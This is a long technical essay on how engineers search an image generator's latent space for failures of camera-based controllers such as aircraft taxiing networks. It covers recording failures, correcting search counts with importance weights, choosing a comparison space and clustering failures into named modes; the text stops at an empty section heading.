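# Grouping and Naming the Failures Found in Image Generators' Latent Spaces

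## Camera controllers, image generators and failure regions

A vision-based controller is a neural network that turns camera images into actions, such as a steering angle or a braking command. Engineers test these controllers in simulation before using them on a road or runway. They can replace the camera with an image generator, a model that makes an image from a vector of numbers, and search for vectors that make the controller fail. The search tends to return hundreds of failures, many of them nearly identical, but engineers want a short list of distinct failure modes, each with a name and a rough frequency.

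### The closed loop

At each time step the system is in some state, which for a taxiing aircraft means its distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. The camera produces an image that depends on the state and on everything else in the scene: light, weather, paint, other vehicles. The controller turns the image into an action, the action moves the system to a new state, and the next image depends on that new state. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write this as

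x(k+1) = D( x(k), C( P( x(k), e(k) ) ) )

where P is the camera, C the controller, D the dynamics, and e(k) the environment at step k. One simulated run of the loop is a rollout.

Because the controller runs in a loop, a misread image does not always lead to a failure. An aircraft that gets one bad position estimate in the middle of the runway will usually recover a moment later, but the same error near the edge may send it off the runway. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as a violation of a safety specification that covers the whole trajectory of states.

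P is difficult to specify because nobody has a formula for what a camera will record. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained an image generator as a substitute. Their aircraft is a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 m/s in the X-Plane flight simulator, with a camera on its right wing. The controller takes a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, estimates the crosstrack position p (metres from the centreline) and the heading error θ, and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer had built this controller for *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), where they looked for failures by adding noise to the pixels. Pixel noise cannot produce a skid mark or a change of light, so Katz and colleagues used a generator instead.

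Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 states, rendered an image for each, and trained a conditional GAN on the pairs. A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a generator to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the generator also takes a label, here the state (p and θ). It also takes two latent variables, each between −1 and 1, to account for differences between images of the same state. In this dataset, those differences come mostly from how far down the runway the aircraft is, which changes how much of a centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a function from four numbers to a steering angle, whose output verification software can bound. They could then guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, given a reasonably small heading error.

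The guarantee covers only the images that this generator can make. To see what the generator left out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. One candidate generator did badly because it produced only images of the gaps between dashes, a defect known as mode collapse. A search over that generator's codes would never return a failure caused by a dash. Generators can also produce unrealistic images. Near the edges of the latent range the images had odd artefacts, so they cut the range to ±0.8. A failure code from beyond that limit might reflect only a defect in the generator.

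### Generators and their latent spaces

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training pulls the codes towards a chosen prior distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Because the encoder can assign a code to any real photograph, an engineer can place failures from the field in the same latent space as failures found by search. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) trained a VAE on front-camera images from a driving simulator, with a mixture of Gaussians as the prior, and connected its decoder to driving controllers. They checked how the controllers responded to images, but not how they behaved in closed loop.

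A plain GAN has no encoder, and its latent code is the random input vector. Style-based GANs, such as StyleGAN, have two more latent spaces. A small mapping network converts the input vector into an intermediate vector, and further layers convert that into style values, which rescale the channels of each layer in the generator. People who edit images often prefer the intermediate or style space because moving in one direction there is more likely to change only one property of the image. The taxiing generator has neither of these spaces, only its two input variables.

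A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the result, so the noise can serve as the code. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers video generators towards events such as collisions and spills, and the starting noise has about a million numbers in a driving model and 50,000 in a robot-manipulation model. When D is this large, almost every draw from a D-dimensional standard Gaussian has a length close to √D. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random draws almost never land near it. Noise with a length far from √D gives implausible video, so *StressDream* adds a penalty that keeps the search near that length. The activations inside the denoising network could also be used to compare images, but they change from one denoising step to the next, so whoever records them must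 choose a step.

In most of these spaces the axes have no particular meaning. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, criticize GANs for this and train a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting. On the taxiing benchmark it reproduces unseen frames better than the 2021 GAN, with as few as 50,000 parameters compared with 2.76 million. This partly avoids the naming problem, but only for conditions that somebody thought of in advance and could record while rendering the training images. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, drop the latent code altogether. They argue that a code without physical meaning forces the verifier to allow a wide range of values, and so far more images than the real camera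 would produce. That is a good argument when the goal is a proof, but the resulting model can't help find which conditions cause failures, since each state has exactly one image and only the state can be searched.

Another choice is how often to draw the latent code. Akinwande and colleagues hold it fixed within each rollout when they collect training data, but let it vary freely at every step when they verify. Each step in their braking benchmark lasts a twentieth of a second, so the verifier must cover cases where daylight comes and goes between frames. The proof is still sound with these extra cases, but a failure that occurs only with such flicker is a poor candidate for a list of things to fix.

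### Failure codes and failure regions

A failure code is a latent code, or a sequence of codes, whose rollout violates the safety requirement. Whether a code causes a failure depends on where the rollout starts. The same code may send an aircraft off the runway if it starts eight metres from the centreline but be harmless if it starts on the centreline, so the record of a failure should include the starting state as well as the code.

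A single failure code does not show whether nearby codes also fail, so it is more useful to look for failure regions. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021), a debugging method for image classifiers, starts from a ball in latent space where the classifier is wrong on every image, then relaxes this condition because it is too strict. Under the relaxed definition, adapted to rollouts, the ball of radius ε around a code z′ is a failure region if the share of codes z with ‖z − z′‖ < ε whose rollouts fail is greater than ρ.

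The threshold ρ sets what share of the codes in a region must fail, and the radius ε sets how large the region is. As an invented example, suppose that 4% of all codes fail. A ball of radius 0.5 around a failure code z′ holds 50 sampled codes, of which 30 (60%) fail, so it counts as a failure region at ρ = 0.5 but not at ρ = 0.75. A ball of radius 1 around z′ holds 400 codes, of which 60 (15%) fail. If the ball grows to include the whole sample, the failure rate falls to 4%. A ball that holds only z′ has a failure rate of 100%, so every failure code is a region by itself. The definition sets no minimum number of codes per region, so anyone who applies it to sampled rollouts has to add one.

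It also assumes that distance in the latent space is meaningful. This is reasonable with ten or fifteen latent dimensions, as in the VAEs of Slack and colleagues. In a million dimensions, the distance between two independent Gaussian draws is within a few units of √(2D) ≈ 1,414, so a ball around a failure code contains either no other draws or nearly all of them. Raw diffusion noise is therefore a poor space to search for failure regions.

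### Sorting failures by hand

Two studies of aircraft taxiing show how much people can learn by inspecting the failures themselves. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, examined TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. They used the simulator directly, with no generator, and varied six parameters: the aircraft's starting position (two numbers) and orientation, the cloud type, the rain and the time of day. In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft reached the centreline in time and kept to it in only 55.2%, and it left the runway in 9.1%. They plotted performance against each parameter and found that it was poor in the early morning and on a stretch where a second runway crosses the first. It was also poor at two or three on a cloudless afternoon, which was puzzling at first because the image is bright and clear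 then. Comparing images, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

Their toolkit, VerifAI, already included clustering algorithms, but simple plots were enough for only six parameters, all named in advance. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had less information to start with. They rendered the camera image at every point of a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of aircraft states and used these images to compute the set of starting states from which the aircraft ends up off the runway. This took about 6.5 hours, against an estimated 67.5 days for simulating a trajectory from each state. They then looked at the images along failing trajectories and found one in which the aircraft steered towards a painted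 strip at the side of the runway, as if the strip were the centreline. When they checked this by covering the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed its run. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find this failure once.

Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the exercise on a wheeled robot that navigates offices by camera. It clipped table corners, headed for gaps narrower than its body, and drove into a glass door with the floor visible through it. It also drove into one wall but not others. When they changed that wall's colour to match another wall's, the predicted path moved back onto the floor.

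The explanations are convincing where Chakraborty and Bansal altered the image and saw the behaviour change, as with the strip and the wall. They did not test the narrow-gap explanation this way. Every explanation began with a person noticing something in a picture, and the paper does not report how many failing states each one accounts for. Chakraborty and Bansal list the manual analysis as a limitation and suggest generative and clustering methods as the remedy.

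### What "mode" can mean

The taxiing results also show why the term "failure mode" needs care. It can mean a dense patch of failing latent codes, a visual condition that the failures share, or a mechanism in the control loop that produces them, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

Night removes one failure and causes another. From certain starting states 110 metres along the runway, the aircraft leaves the runway in the morning but not at night, because in the dark the network no longer detects the misleading strip. From some states at 190 metres, it leaves the runway at night but not in the morning, because the centreline is too dim. If a generator were trained on both morning and night images of this runway, the codes that make night images might form a neat failing patch for rollouts that start at 190 metres, and a person who looked at the decoded images would call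 it "night". But the mechanism is a centreline too faint for the network to detect, which worn paint could also produce in daylight, from codes in a different part of the space. The engineer would then have two patches with different conditions and the same mechanism.

The shadow that Fremont and colleagues found is a smaller example of the same problem. "Clear afternoon" accurately describes the failures but would have been useless for guiding the repair.

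Fixing the controller depends on knowing the mechanism behind a failure. A search returns patches, and a person can see conditions in the images, so a procedure has to start from these and work towards the mechanism.

### A worked example

Suppose, then, that an engineer has a generator for a taxiing aircraft that is richer than the 2021 one, able to vary the light, the paint and the traffic as well as the view down the runway. This example is invented, numbers included. The engineer draws codes from the prior and runs 10,000 rollouts. In 400 of them the aircraft leaves the runway. Someone who knew everything about the scenes would sort the 400 like this:

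| Group (invented) | What the scenes have in common | Failures | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | dark scenes | 200 | 50% |
| B | painted markings beside the centreline | 120 | 30% |
| C | a vehicle hides the centreline | 60 | 15% |
| Unassigned | nothing evident | 20 | 5% |

The labels describe conditions. Nothing in the table settles whether the 200 dark scenes fail for one reason or for several.

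The engineer has the 400 rollouts but no table, and starts by recording enough about each failure to compare it with the others and choosing the space in which to compare them. Next the engineer groups the failures, looks for attributes such as time of day or occlusion that set each group apart, and names each group. The names are guesses until the engineer changes the named condition, reruns the rollouts and checks whether the failures go away. The engineer then repeats the procedure with a different seed or generator to see whether the same groups come back, and only after that retrains the controller or restricts the conditions in which it may operate.

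## Recording failures and choosing a space to compare them in

Simulation is slow and storage is cheap, so it is worth saving more data about each of the 400 failures than the first analysis needs. The choice of space also matters because failures that look similar by one measure may have little in common by another.

### What to save for each failure

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) represents a rollout as s = f(x), where x is the sequence of random disturbances, s is the resulting sequence of states, and f is the simulator together with the controller. If x includes every source of randomness, then x and the starting state determine the rollout. When an image generator supplies the camera images, the latent code or sequence of codes serves as x. An engineer who keeps the codes, the starting state and the exact versions of the generator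 and controller can rerun any failure, either unchanged or with one thing changed.

Sources of randomness in a simulator are easy to miss. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car at an intersection where the other vehicle's driving style and the car's own destination vary at random. The same starting state and sensor noise can therefore end in a collision in one run and not in the next, so the record of a failure in such a simulator should also include the random seed.

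| Item to save | What the engineer cannot do without it |
| --- | --- |
| Latent code or sequence of codes | Rerun the failure, or change one condition and rerun it |
| Starting state and random seed | Separate the effect of the scene from the effect of a bad start |
| Images from before the failure | Describe the scene once the generator has changed |
| Actions | Find the step at which the controller first went wrong |
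| Trajectory of states | See how the aircraft left the runway, and how badly |
| Probability density with which the search drew the code | Estimate how common the failure is |
| Matched successful rollouts | Separate what is peculiar to failures from what is common to all scenes |

The image at the moment of failure often doesn't show its cause. An aircraft may drift for several seconds before it crosses the runway's edge, and by then the camera shows mostly grass, whatever started the drift. The images should therefore start before the controller's first large error. They should also stop at the failure, because a grouping algorithm could easily treat what happens afterwards as a separate failure mode. A few of the collisions that Wang and colleagues recorded, for example, had odd sideways movements caused by abnormal steering after the crash.

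People tend to leave out the successful rollouts, and without them the failures are hard to interpret. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, trained a network to sort photographs of faces into "old" and "young". Women made up 55.0% of the old faces that it got wrong but only 39.5% of all the old faces, and the first figure means little without the second. For a closed loop, a good control has the same starting state as the failure and a different code, so that the start can't explain the difference in outcome. The most informative control is the successful code nearest to the failing one.

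### Why search counts are not frequencies

If the engineer draws codes at random from the prior, as in the worked example, the share of failures in each group estimates how common that group is under the prior. Random drawing is practical when 4% of rollouts fail, but many systems fail far less often. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, needed two billion simulations, or about 520 days on a single processor core, to randomly sample 1,000 failures of a simulated lunar lander that failed about once in two million runs.

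Engineers therefore use a search aimed at finding failures, and the search method affects how many of each kind they find. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, usually one or two Gaussians, to the disturbances that came closest to causing failure, then samples new disturbances from it. If the failures lie in several separate regions, a Gaussian tends to cover only one of them or to spread over the safe region between them. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose the disturbances most likely to end in failure. This objective doesn't reward the agent for looking for a second kind of failure once it has found a good first one.

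The method that Delecki and colleagues propose, DiFS, aims at the whole distribution of failures:

p*(x) ∝ 1[ x causes a failure ] · p(x)

This is the prior p with all the safe disturbances removed. In a perfect sample from it, the counts of failures would match their frequencies. DiFS approximates this distribution in rounds, using a diffusion model that takes as input a requested "robustness", a number that measures how far a run stays from failure. In each round it generates disturbances for robustness values between the current threshold and failure, simulates them, and tightens the threshold to a low quantile of the resulting robustness values. It then retrains the model on all the disturbances so far whose robustness falls below the threshold.

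To judge the result, Delecki and colleagues compared generated failures with 1,000 failures from random sampling. They drew a ball around each random failure, with a radius equal to the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the others. *Coverage* is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated failure. Wang and colleagues used the same measure in their driving study. They adapted the method to varying starting states and trained one diffusion model for each direction from which the other vehicle can arrive.

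| Problem | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy method | Coverage, adaptive stress testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.002 |
| Lunar lander | 0.88 | found no failures | below 0.04 |
| Intersection, vehicle from north | 0.90 | 0.48 | not tested |
| Intersection, vehicle from east | 0.78 | 0.38 | not tested |
| Intersection, vehicle from west | 0.43 | 0.24 | not tested |
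| Intersection, vehicle from south | 0.80 | found no failures | not tested |

On the lander, 91% of the disturbances that adaptive stress testing produced caused a failure, compared with 67% for DiFS, but adaptive stress testing's coverage was close to zero because it kept finding much the same failure. On the F-16, the cross-entropy method's coverage varied between random seeds by about as much as its average (0.34 ± 0.36), so a single run could have given an engineer a fairly complete picture of the failures or almost nothing.

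Low coverage doesn't always mean that the search missed a failure mode. When Delecki and colleagues projected the disturbances onto two dimensions, the F-16's failures formed one broad group, so the low-coverage searches had missed most of that group's spread. In the driving study, with the other vehicle coming from the north, the cross-entropy method produced too many failures of a kind that is rare under random sampling and too few of two kinds at either side, so an engineer who ranked failure modes by count would have started with the wrong one. The diffusion model did better, but with the vehicle coming from the west it still left more than half of the balls empty.

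Both studies simulate a closed loop without images. The disturbances are noise on torques, positions and similar quantities, with at most 1,200 numbers per run. I see no reason why a search over image codes would avoid the same bias, since the bias comes from how these methods search.

### Correcting the counts

If the search draws code z with density q(z), and the prior gives it density p(z), each failure can carry an importance weight:

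w(z) = p(z) / q(z)

A code's weight is below 1 if the search oversamples it and above 1 if the search undersamples it. A group's corrected share is the total weight of its failures divided by the total weight of all failures.

Suppose that the engineer runs a search of 10,000 rollouts on the invented taxiing aircraft, and it returns 1,000 failures from the three groups.

| Group (invented) | Failures found | Raw share | Mean weight | Weighted count | Corrected share |
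| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, dark scenes | 200 | 20% | 1.0 | 200 | 53% |
| B, painted markings | 700 | 70% | 0.17 | 119 | 31% |
| C, hidden centreline | 100 | 10% | 0.6 | 60 | 16% |

Group B's mean weight is 0.17, so the search hit that group about six times as often as random draws would have. The weighted counts of 200, 119 and 60 nearly match the 200, 120 and 60 the engineer got by random sampling. Ranking by raw counts would have put painted markings first, although dark scenes cause more failures.

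The correction needs a known q. The cross-entropy method samples from a distribution with a formula, so q can be computed. That distribution changes each round, so the engineer has to save the density of each code when the search draws it. Genetic algorithms and gradient-based optimisers have no such formula, so their counts stay uncorrected. Diffusion models are an intermediate case. Delecki and colleagues list the potential to compute likelihoods among the models' advantages, but report no weights.

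Weighting also can't recover a group that the search never visited, and in many dimensions the weights can become too uneven to use. Suppose codes have 100 coordinates and the search shifts the mean of the Gaussian by only 0.3 in each. The usual measure of how many equally weighted draws a weighted sample is equivalent to is (Σw)² / Σw². Here the shift reduces it by a factor of e⁹, about 8,100, so for estimating an average over all codes, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about one draw from the prior. Estimates for failures that lie in the direction of the shift are less affected, but the engineer should compute this number for each group before trusting its share.

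Even perfect weights only give frequencies under the prior, which reflects the generator's training images. If half of those images showed night but the aircraft taxis at night one time in ten, the share of dark scenes has to be corrected again using operating records.

### Six ways to compare two failures

| Space | Two failures are close when | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw latent code | the generator received similar numbers | In many dimensions almost all codes are about equally far apart |
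| Intermediate or style code | the generator rescaled its layers in similar ways, which often means similar scene properties | Only style-based generators have one |
| Image embedding | a separately trained network gives their images similar vectors | A small detail that misleads the controller may hardly change the vector |
| Controller's own features | the controller's inner layers respond to them in similar ways | Different conditions that lead to the same action may merge |
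| Driving behaviour | the aircraft moved in a similar way before leaving the runway | Different conditions can cause the same drift |
| Text description | a captioning or tagging model produces similar words | Whatever the model leaves out disappears |

The centreline can be too faint to detect either because it is night or because the paint is worn. An image embedding will probably put these two failures far apart. The controller's own features may put them together, because the network lacks the same information in both. The image embedding is therefore better for listing conditions to avoid, while the features may help an engineer repair the controller.

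Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, give some evidence of what closeness means inside a controller. They trained image-based controllers to copy expert demonstrations and examined the vectors passed from the image encoder to the part that chooses actions. In a lunar-lander game with four possible actions, the vectors formed four tight clusters, one for each action. In a task where a robot pushes an object to a target, the actions are continuous, and the vectors clustered by whether the target was left or right of the object, above or below it, and rotated one way or the other relative to it. These are mostly properties of the control problem and don't involve lighting or background.

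If a taxiing controller behaves like this, an image in which it mistakes a painted strip for the centreline should lie among images of an aircraft that really is off to one side, which would help to show the mechanism. But Qi and colleagues measured the clusters on training data, and the clusters weakened with fewer demonstrations, so the features of unfamiliar failing images may cluster less clearly.

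### The geometry of latent codes

Comparing raw codes needs no extra network, but in high dimensions the distances between independent codes are nearly the same. Like the diffusion noise described earlier, d-dimensional Gaussian codes lie near a shell of radius √d, and two independent codes are about √(2d) apart. That distance varies by only about 1 regardless of d. With 2 dimensions, the variation is about half the typical distance, but with 512 dimensions it is about 3% of a typical distance of 32.

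Suppose a single coordinate controls darkness, with a value of 3 in dark scenes and 0 in light ones, and the other 511 coordinates are random. Two dark scenes are then about 31.97 apart, and a dark and a light scene about 32.11. The gap of 0.14 is much smaller than the random variation between pairs, so a clustering algorithm has little chance of finding the dark scenes, even though one coordinate identifies them perfectly.

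The shell also makes averages misleading. A typical 512-dimensional code has length 22.6, but the midpoint between two independent codes has length 16, and the average of a hundred has length 2.3. An image decoded from a group's average may therefore look like none of its members, so showing the member nearest the average is safer.

Equal steps in the code also don't change the image by equal amounts. Let g be the generator and J(z) its Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. For a small step δ,

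‖g(z + δ) − g(z)‖² ≈ δᵀ J(z)ᵀ J(z) δ

The matrix JᵀJ, called the *pull-back metric*, measures a step in latent space by the change it makes in the image. For example, if there are two latent coordinates and JᵀJ = diag(25, 0.04) at some code, a step of 0.1 along the first axis changes the image by 0.5, and the same step along the second changes it by 0.02. At another code the numbers may be reversed.

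The distance between two codes is then the length of the shortest path between them, where the length of a path z(t) is

L = ∫ √( ż(t)ᵀ J(z(t))ᵀ J(z(t)) ż(t) ) dt

An engineer can use this without building J by decoding, say, twenty codes along the straight line between two failures and adding up the differences between neighbouring images. The sum gives the length of the straight path, which can be longer than the shortest path.

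Pixel distance is also a poor measure, because a slight change in brightness alters every pixel while a distant vehicle on the centreline alters only a few. Including a second network in g fixes this by making the formula measure changes in an image embedding or in the controller's features. The formula could also measure changes in the steering angle, but then J has one row and JᵀJ counts only one direction at each code. Small steps perpendicular to that direction have length zero, including many that change the scene completely.

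### Experiments on the choice of space

Image embeddings avoid much of this trouble, but only if images with similar embeddings share properties that a person can name. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) tested this with CLIP, a network that places images and captions in one shared space. It measured the distance in that space between pairs of face photographs, each labelled with 40 attributes, and between pairs of bird photographs, each labelled with 312. Two random faces are 9.49 apart on average, and two faces that share at least five attributes are 8.89 apart. The probability that a pair sharing at least five attributes is farther apart than a random pair is 0.34; it would be 0.5 if shared attributes made no difference. For birds that share at least 24 attributes, the probability is 0.12.

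They also took the 50 nearest neighbours of a face in CLIP's space and counted the attributes that at least 80% of them had. The average was 2.91, compared with 7.55 when they chose the neighbours by their attributes instead. For birds, the averages were 1.46 and 12.34.

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that clusters in an embedding are the wrong starting point, and their method begins with tags. The pair distances support a weaker conclusion, that closeness in CLIP is a real but noisy sign of shared attributes. The neighbour counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a neighbourhood chosen for its shared attributes will have many of them. Each image set also contains only faces or only birds, and none of the images is a failure. Still, images of one runway are at least as uniform as photographs of faces, so the engineer should expect similar noise.

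Jain and colleagues compared three spaces on a task closer to failure analysis. They trained the face classifier on data with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men, so that it made more mistakes on the rarer groups. In each space, they fitted a linear classifier to separate the face classifier's mistakes from its successes, then checked how well the linear classifier picked out the rarer groups. CLIP did best, and features from Inception, a network trained on ordinary labelled photographs, were only slightly worse. The face classifier's own features did little better than its confidence scores.

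Jain and colleagues attribute the last result to memorisation. The classifier fitted its training data perfectly, so it had probably memorised the few old women there and would place new ones elsewhere in its feature space. This may matter less for rollouts in a generator, where all the images are new to the controller, but the result is still a reason not to use the controller's features alone.

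Before comparing CLIP vectors, they subtracted the mean of the training images, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescaled each vector to length 1. Images of the same runway have much in common, and without the subtraction those shared features would dominate every comparison.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) instead trained an embedding on rollouts of robot arms. Its network combines an image with a short text and produces 512 numbers. The network learns to predict success or failure, and also to place rollouts with the same outcome close together and push those with different outcomes apart, up to a set margin. The resulting groups were compact and well separated, with silhouette scores between 0.84 and 0.95 on five combinations of task and controller. The silhouette score compares an item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other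 group, and its maximum is 1.

These scores are less encouraging for a failure taxonomy than they seem, because the training pulls all failures together, whatever their cause, and a taxonomy has to tell them apart. A lighting test gives some sign of this effect. Sagar and colleagues dimmed a light in five stages, and the distance from the first stage grew each time, from 0 to 0.22, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.67. The largest jump came between the second and third stages, where the robot went from failing to succeeding. The distances do change with the light, but they seem to depend more on whether the robot succeeds.

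In another comparison, Sagar and colleagues measured how well the embedding separates different changes to the scene, using the error relative to an ideal in which each change resembles only itself. The error was 0.18 for images and text with the extra training objective, and 0.62 for images alone. So the differences between conditions do not disappear entirely. But some of the separation may come from the text, which the system builds automatically from the change it applied and which is not available in a search over latent codes.

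None of these experiments uses failures found by searching an image generator. Based on the available evidence, the engineer's best first choice is a general-purpose image embedding, standardised as Jain and colleagues did. The controller's features and the trajectories are worth keeping to re-examine each group.

### Failures with a sequence of codes

When the code changes during the rollout, a failure is a list of T codes with d numbers each, and all the problems of high dimension grow with T. Each importance weight becomes a product of T ratios, one per step, so the weights also become more uneven.

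The disturbances that cause a failure sometimes follow a simple pattern. Delecki and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the disturbances that DiFS generated. For a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright, each failure was a list of 100 torques, and the failures formed two groups, one for steady pushes in each direction. The lander's failures, with 400 numbers each, also formed two groups, which correspond to constant errors in its observed position and orientation that make it drift. The intersection and F-16 failures showed no separate groups, either in this analysis or with UMAP, a non-linear method whose plots can change from run to run.

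A steady push is easy to find because all the numbers in the list shift together, but a brief event is harder. For example, a vehicle might hide the centreline for ten steps, starting at step 20 in one failure and step 60 in another. Compared step by step, the two sequences have nothing in common, although an engineer would call them the same failure. Counting time backwards from the failure helps only if the delay between cause and failure is constant, and that delay depends on how far the aircraft was from the edge. A better reference point is the first step at which the controller's action clearly differs from its action in a successful rollout with the same starting state.

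The matched rollout can also show which part of the sequence matters. The engineer replaces the codes outside some window with those of the successful rollout, reruns the simulation, and keeps narrowing the window while the aircraft still leaves the runway. The engineer then embeds the images in the remaining window. The splice can make the scene change abruptly between two frames, so the engineer should check that this jump isn't causing the failure. No short window will reproduce a slow failure like the lander's drift, so an average over the whole run describes it better.

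## Grouping failure codes into modes

The engineer now has 400 failing rollouts and a space in which to compare them. A clustering algorithm can sort them into groups in seconds, but it sorts by whatever varies most among the images, which may have little to do with why the aircraft left the runway.

### Defuse, step by step

The definition of a failure region given earlier comes from *Defuse*, a method that also covers how to find these regions and what to do with them. Slack and colleagues tried it on three image classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers in street photographs (SVHN) and German traffic signs.

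The method first encodes every training image with a VAE, adds a little random noise to the code, and decodes the result. It keeps the new image if the classifier's label for it differs from the original's true label. This assumes that a little noise leaves a 6 looking like a 6, so a different label is probably a mistake.

The noise comes from a Beta distribution, which gives numbers between 0 and 1. With the settings that Slack and colleagues chose, nearly all the values lie close to 0.5. Their printed algorithm adds these values directly, which would raise every coordinate of every code by about 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the noise first would fix this, so that the search could move in all directions.

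The next step fits a Gaussian mixture to the failing codes, which treats them as draws from several overlapping Gaussian clouds:

p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ), k = 1, …, K

Each component k has a centre μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a weight πₖ, the share of codes it accounts for. Nobody knows the number of failure modes in advance, so Slack and colleagues used a Dirichlet-process prior, which lets the data decide how many components to use. In its truncated form, the weights come from breaking a stick of length 1 into K pieces:

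vₖ ~ Beta(1, α), πₖ = vₖ (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₖ₋₁), v_K = 1

Each break removes a random fraction vₖ of what remains, and the last piece is whatever is left. With α = 1, the average weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the prior favours a few large components unless the codes support more. Slack and colleagues set K = 100, fitted the mixture to at most 50,000 failing codes, and kept only components with a weight above 0.01. On the 400 taxiing failures, that cut-off would remove any component with four failures or fewer.

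Slack and colleagues then drew ten codes from each component, decoded them, and showed each image to five annotators, whose majority vote set the correct label. If the classifier disagreed with more than half of the ten labels, they counted the component as a failure region and gave the whole region the most common label. Finally, they generated 256 images per region and fine-tuned the classifier on them along with the original training data.

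| Dataset | Failure regions | Accuracy on regions before | After fine-tuning without clustering | After Defuse | Test accuracy, before and after Defuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 19 | 29.1% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 98.3%, 99.1% |
| SVHN | 6 | 31.2% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 93.2%, 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% | not tested | 85.6% | 98.7%, 97.7% |

The regions were easy to describe. One contained thin 6s that the classifier labeled as 1s, and the traffic-sign classifier labeled some 50 km/h signs as 80 km/h signs.

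Fine-tuning on individually labelled failures doubled the accuracy on the regions, but Slack and colleagues call this gain marginal and conclude that the clustering step is critical. The comparison also favours *Defuse*, because the test images come from the same components as its fine-tuning images. To keep each region to one class, Slack and colleagues multiplied the components' variance by 0.5 for MNIST and by 0.01 for the other two datasets before drawing from them. The 99.9% on SVHN is therefore accuracy on images very similar to those the classifier had just learned, and does not show how well it handles the rest of the region.

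Some of the failures may come from ambiguous images rather than a flaw in the classifier. On average, 66.6% of annotators agreed on the label of an SVHN image from a failure region, compared with 83.2% for other generated images. Slack and colleagues labelled the traffic signs themselves because few annotators know all 43 types, and they acknowledge that this was less rigorous.

The clustering step also works in a closed loop, but the labelling step does not. Every image in a region of thin 6s can share one label, but the correct steering angle depends on the aircraft's position, so no single label is right for a whole region of failing rollouts. Slack and colleagues also used only small VAEs.

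### Gradient search in a conditional VAE

*Defuse* needs people to label its images because a plain VAE does not guarantee which class a generated image will belong to. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, 2025) avoids this with a conditional VAE, whose decoder also takes the class label as input. The correct label for each generated traffic sign is therefore known in advance.

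They also replaced random noise with a directed search. The search draws a 16-dimensional code z, with each coordinate between −1 and 1, and looks for a small shift δ that makes the classifier fail. It repeats the following step 20 times, where L is the classifier's error on the image decoded from z + δ:

δ ← clip( δ + 0.05 · sign(∇L), −0.5, 0.5 )

Random codes made their main traffic-sign classifier fail 7.8% of the time, and this search raised the failure rate to 75.9%. It raised a more accurate classifier's failure rate from 1.7% to 44.2%.

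Speth and colleagues then took the images for which the classifier gave the correct class a low probability, and clustered their codes with HDBSCAN (explained below). To check whether the clusters would reveal a known fault, they trained another classifier on data in which the images with bright borders, about 10% of the total, had the wrong labels. For the "no passing" sign, they measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the average code of bright-bordered images, defined as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The original classifier's three clusters were all at least 1.09 away. The faulty classifier had a cluster of 385 codes only 0.41 away, and its centre decoded to a sign with a bright background.

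This is good evidence that clustering can recover a fault, but brightness was a relatively easy test. Speth and colleagues chose it because the original classifier's failures already clustered by brightness and the VAE's codes captured it. A fault that the latent space represents poorly would be harder to find. The method also failed on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because the conditional VAE produced only blurred images. In a closed loop, the gradient would have to pass through the controller, the generator and the dynamics at every time step.

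### Choosing a clustering algorithm

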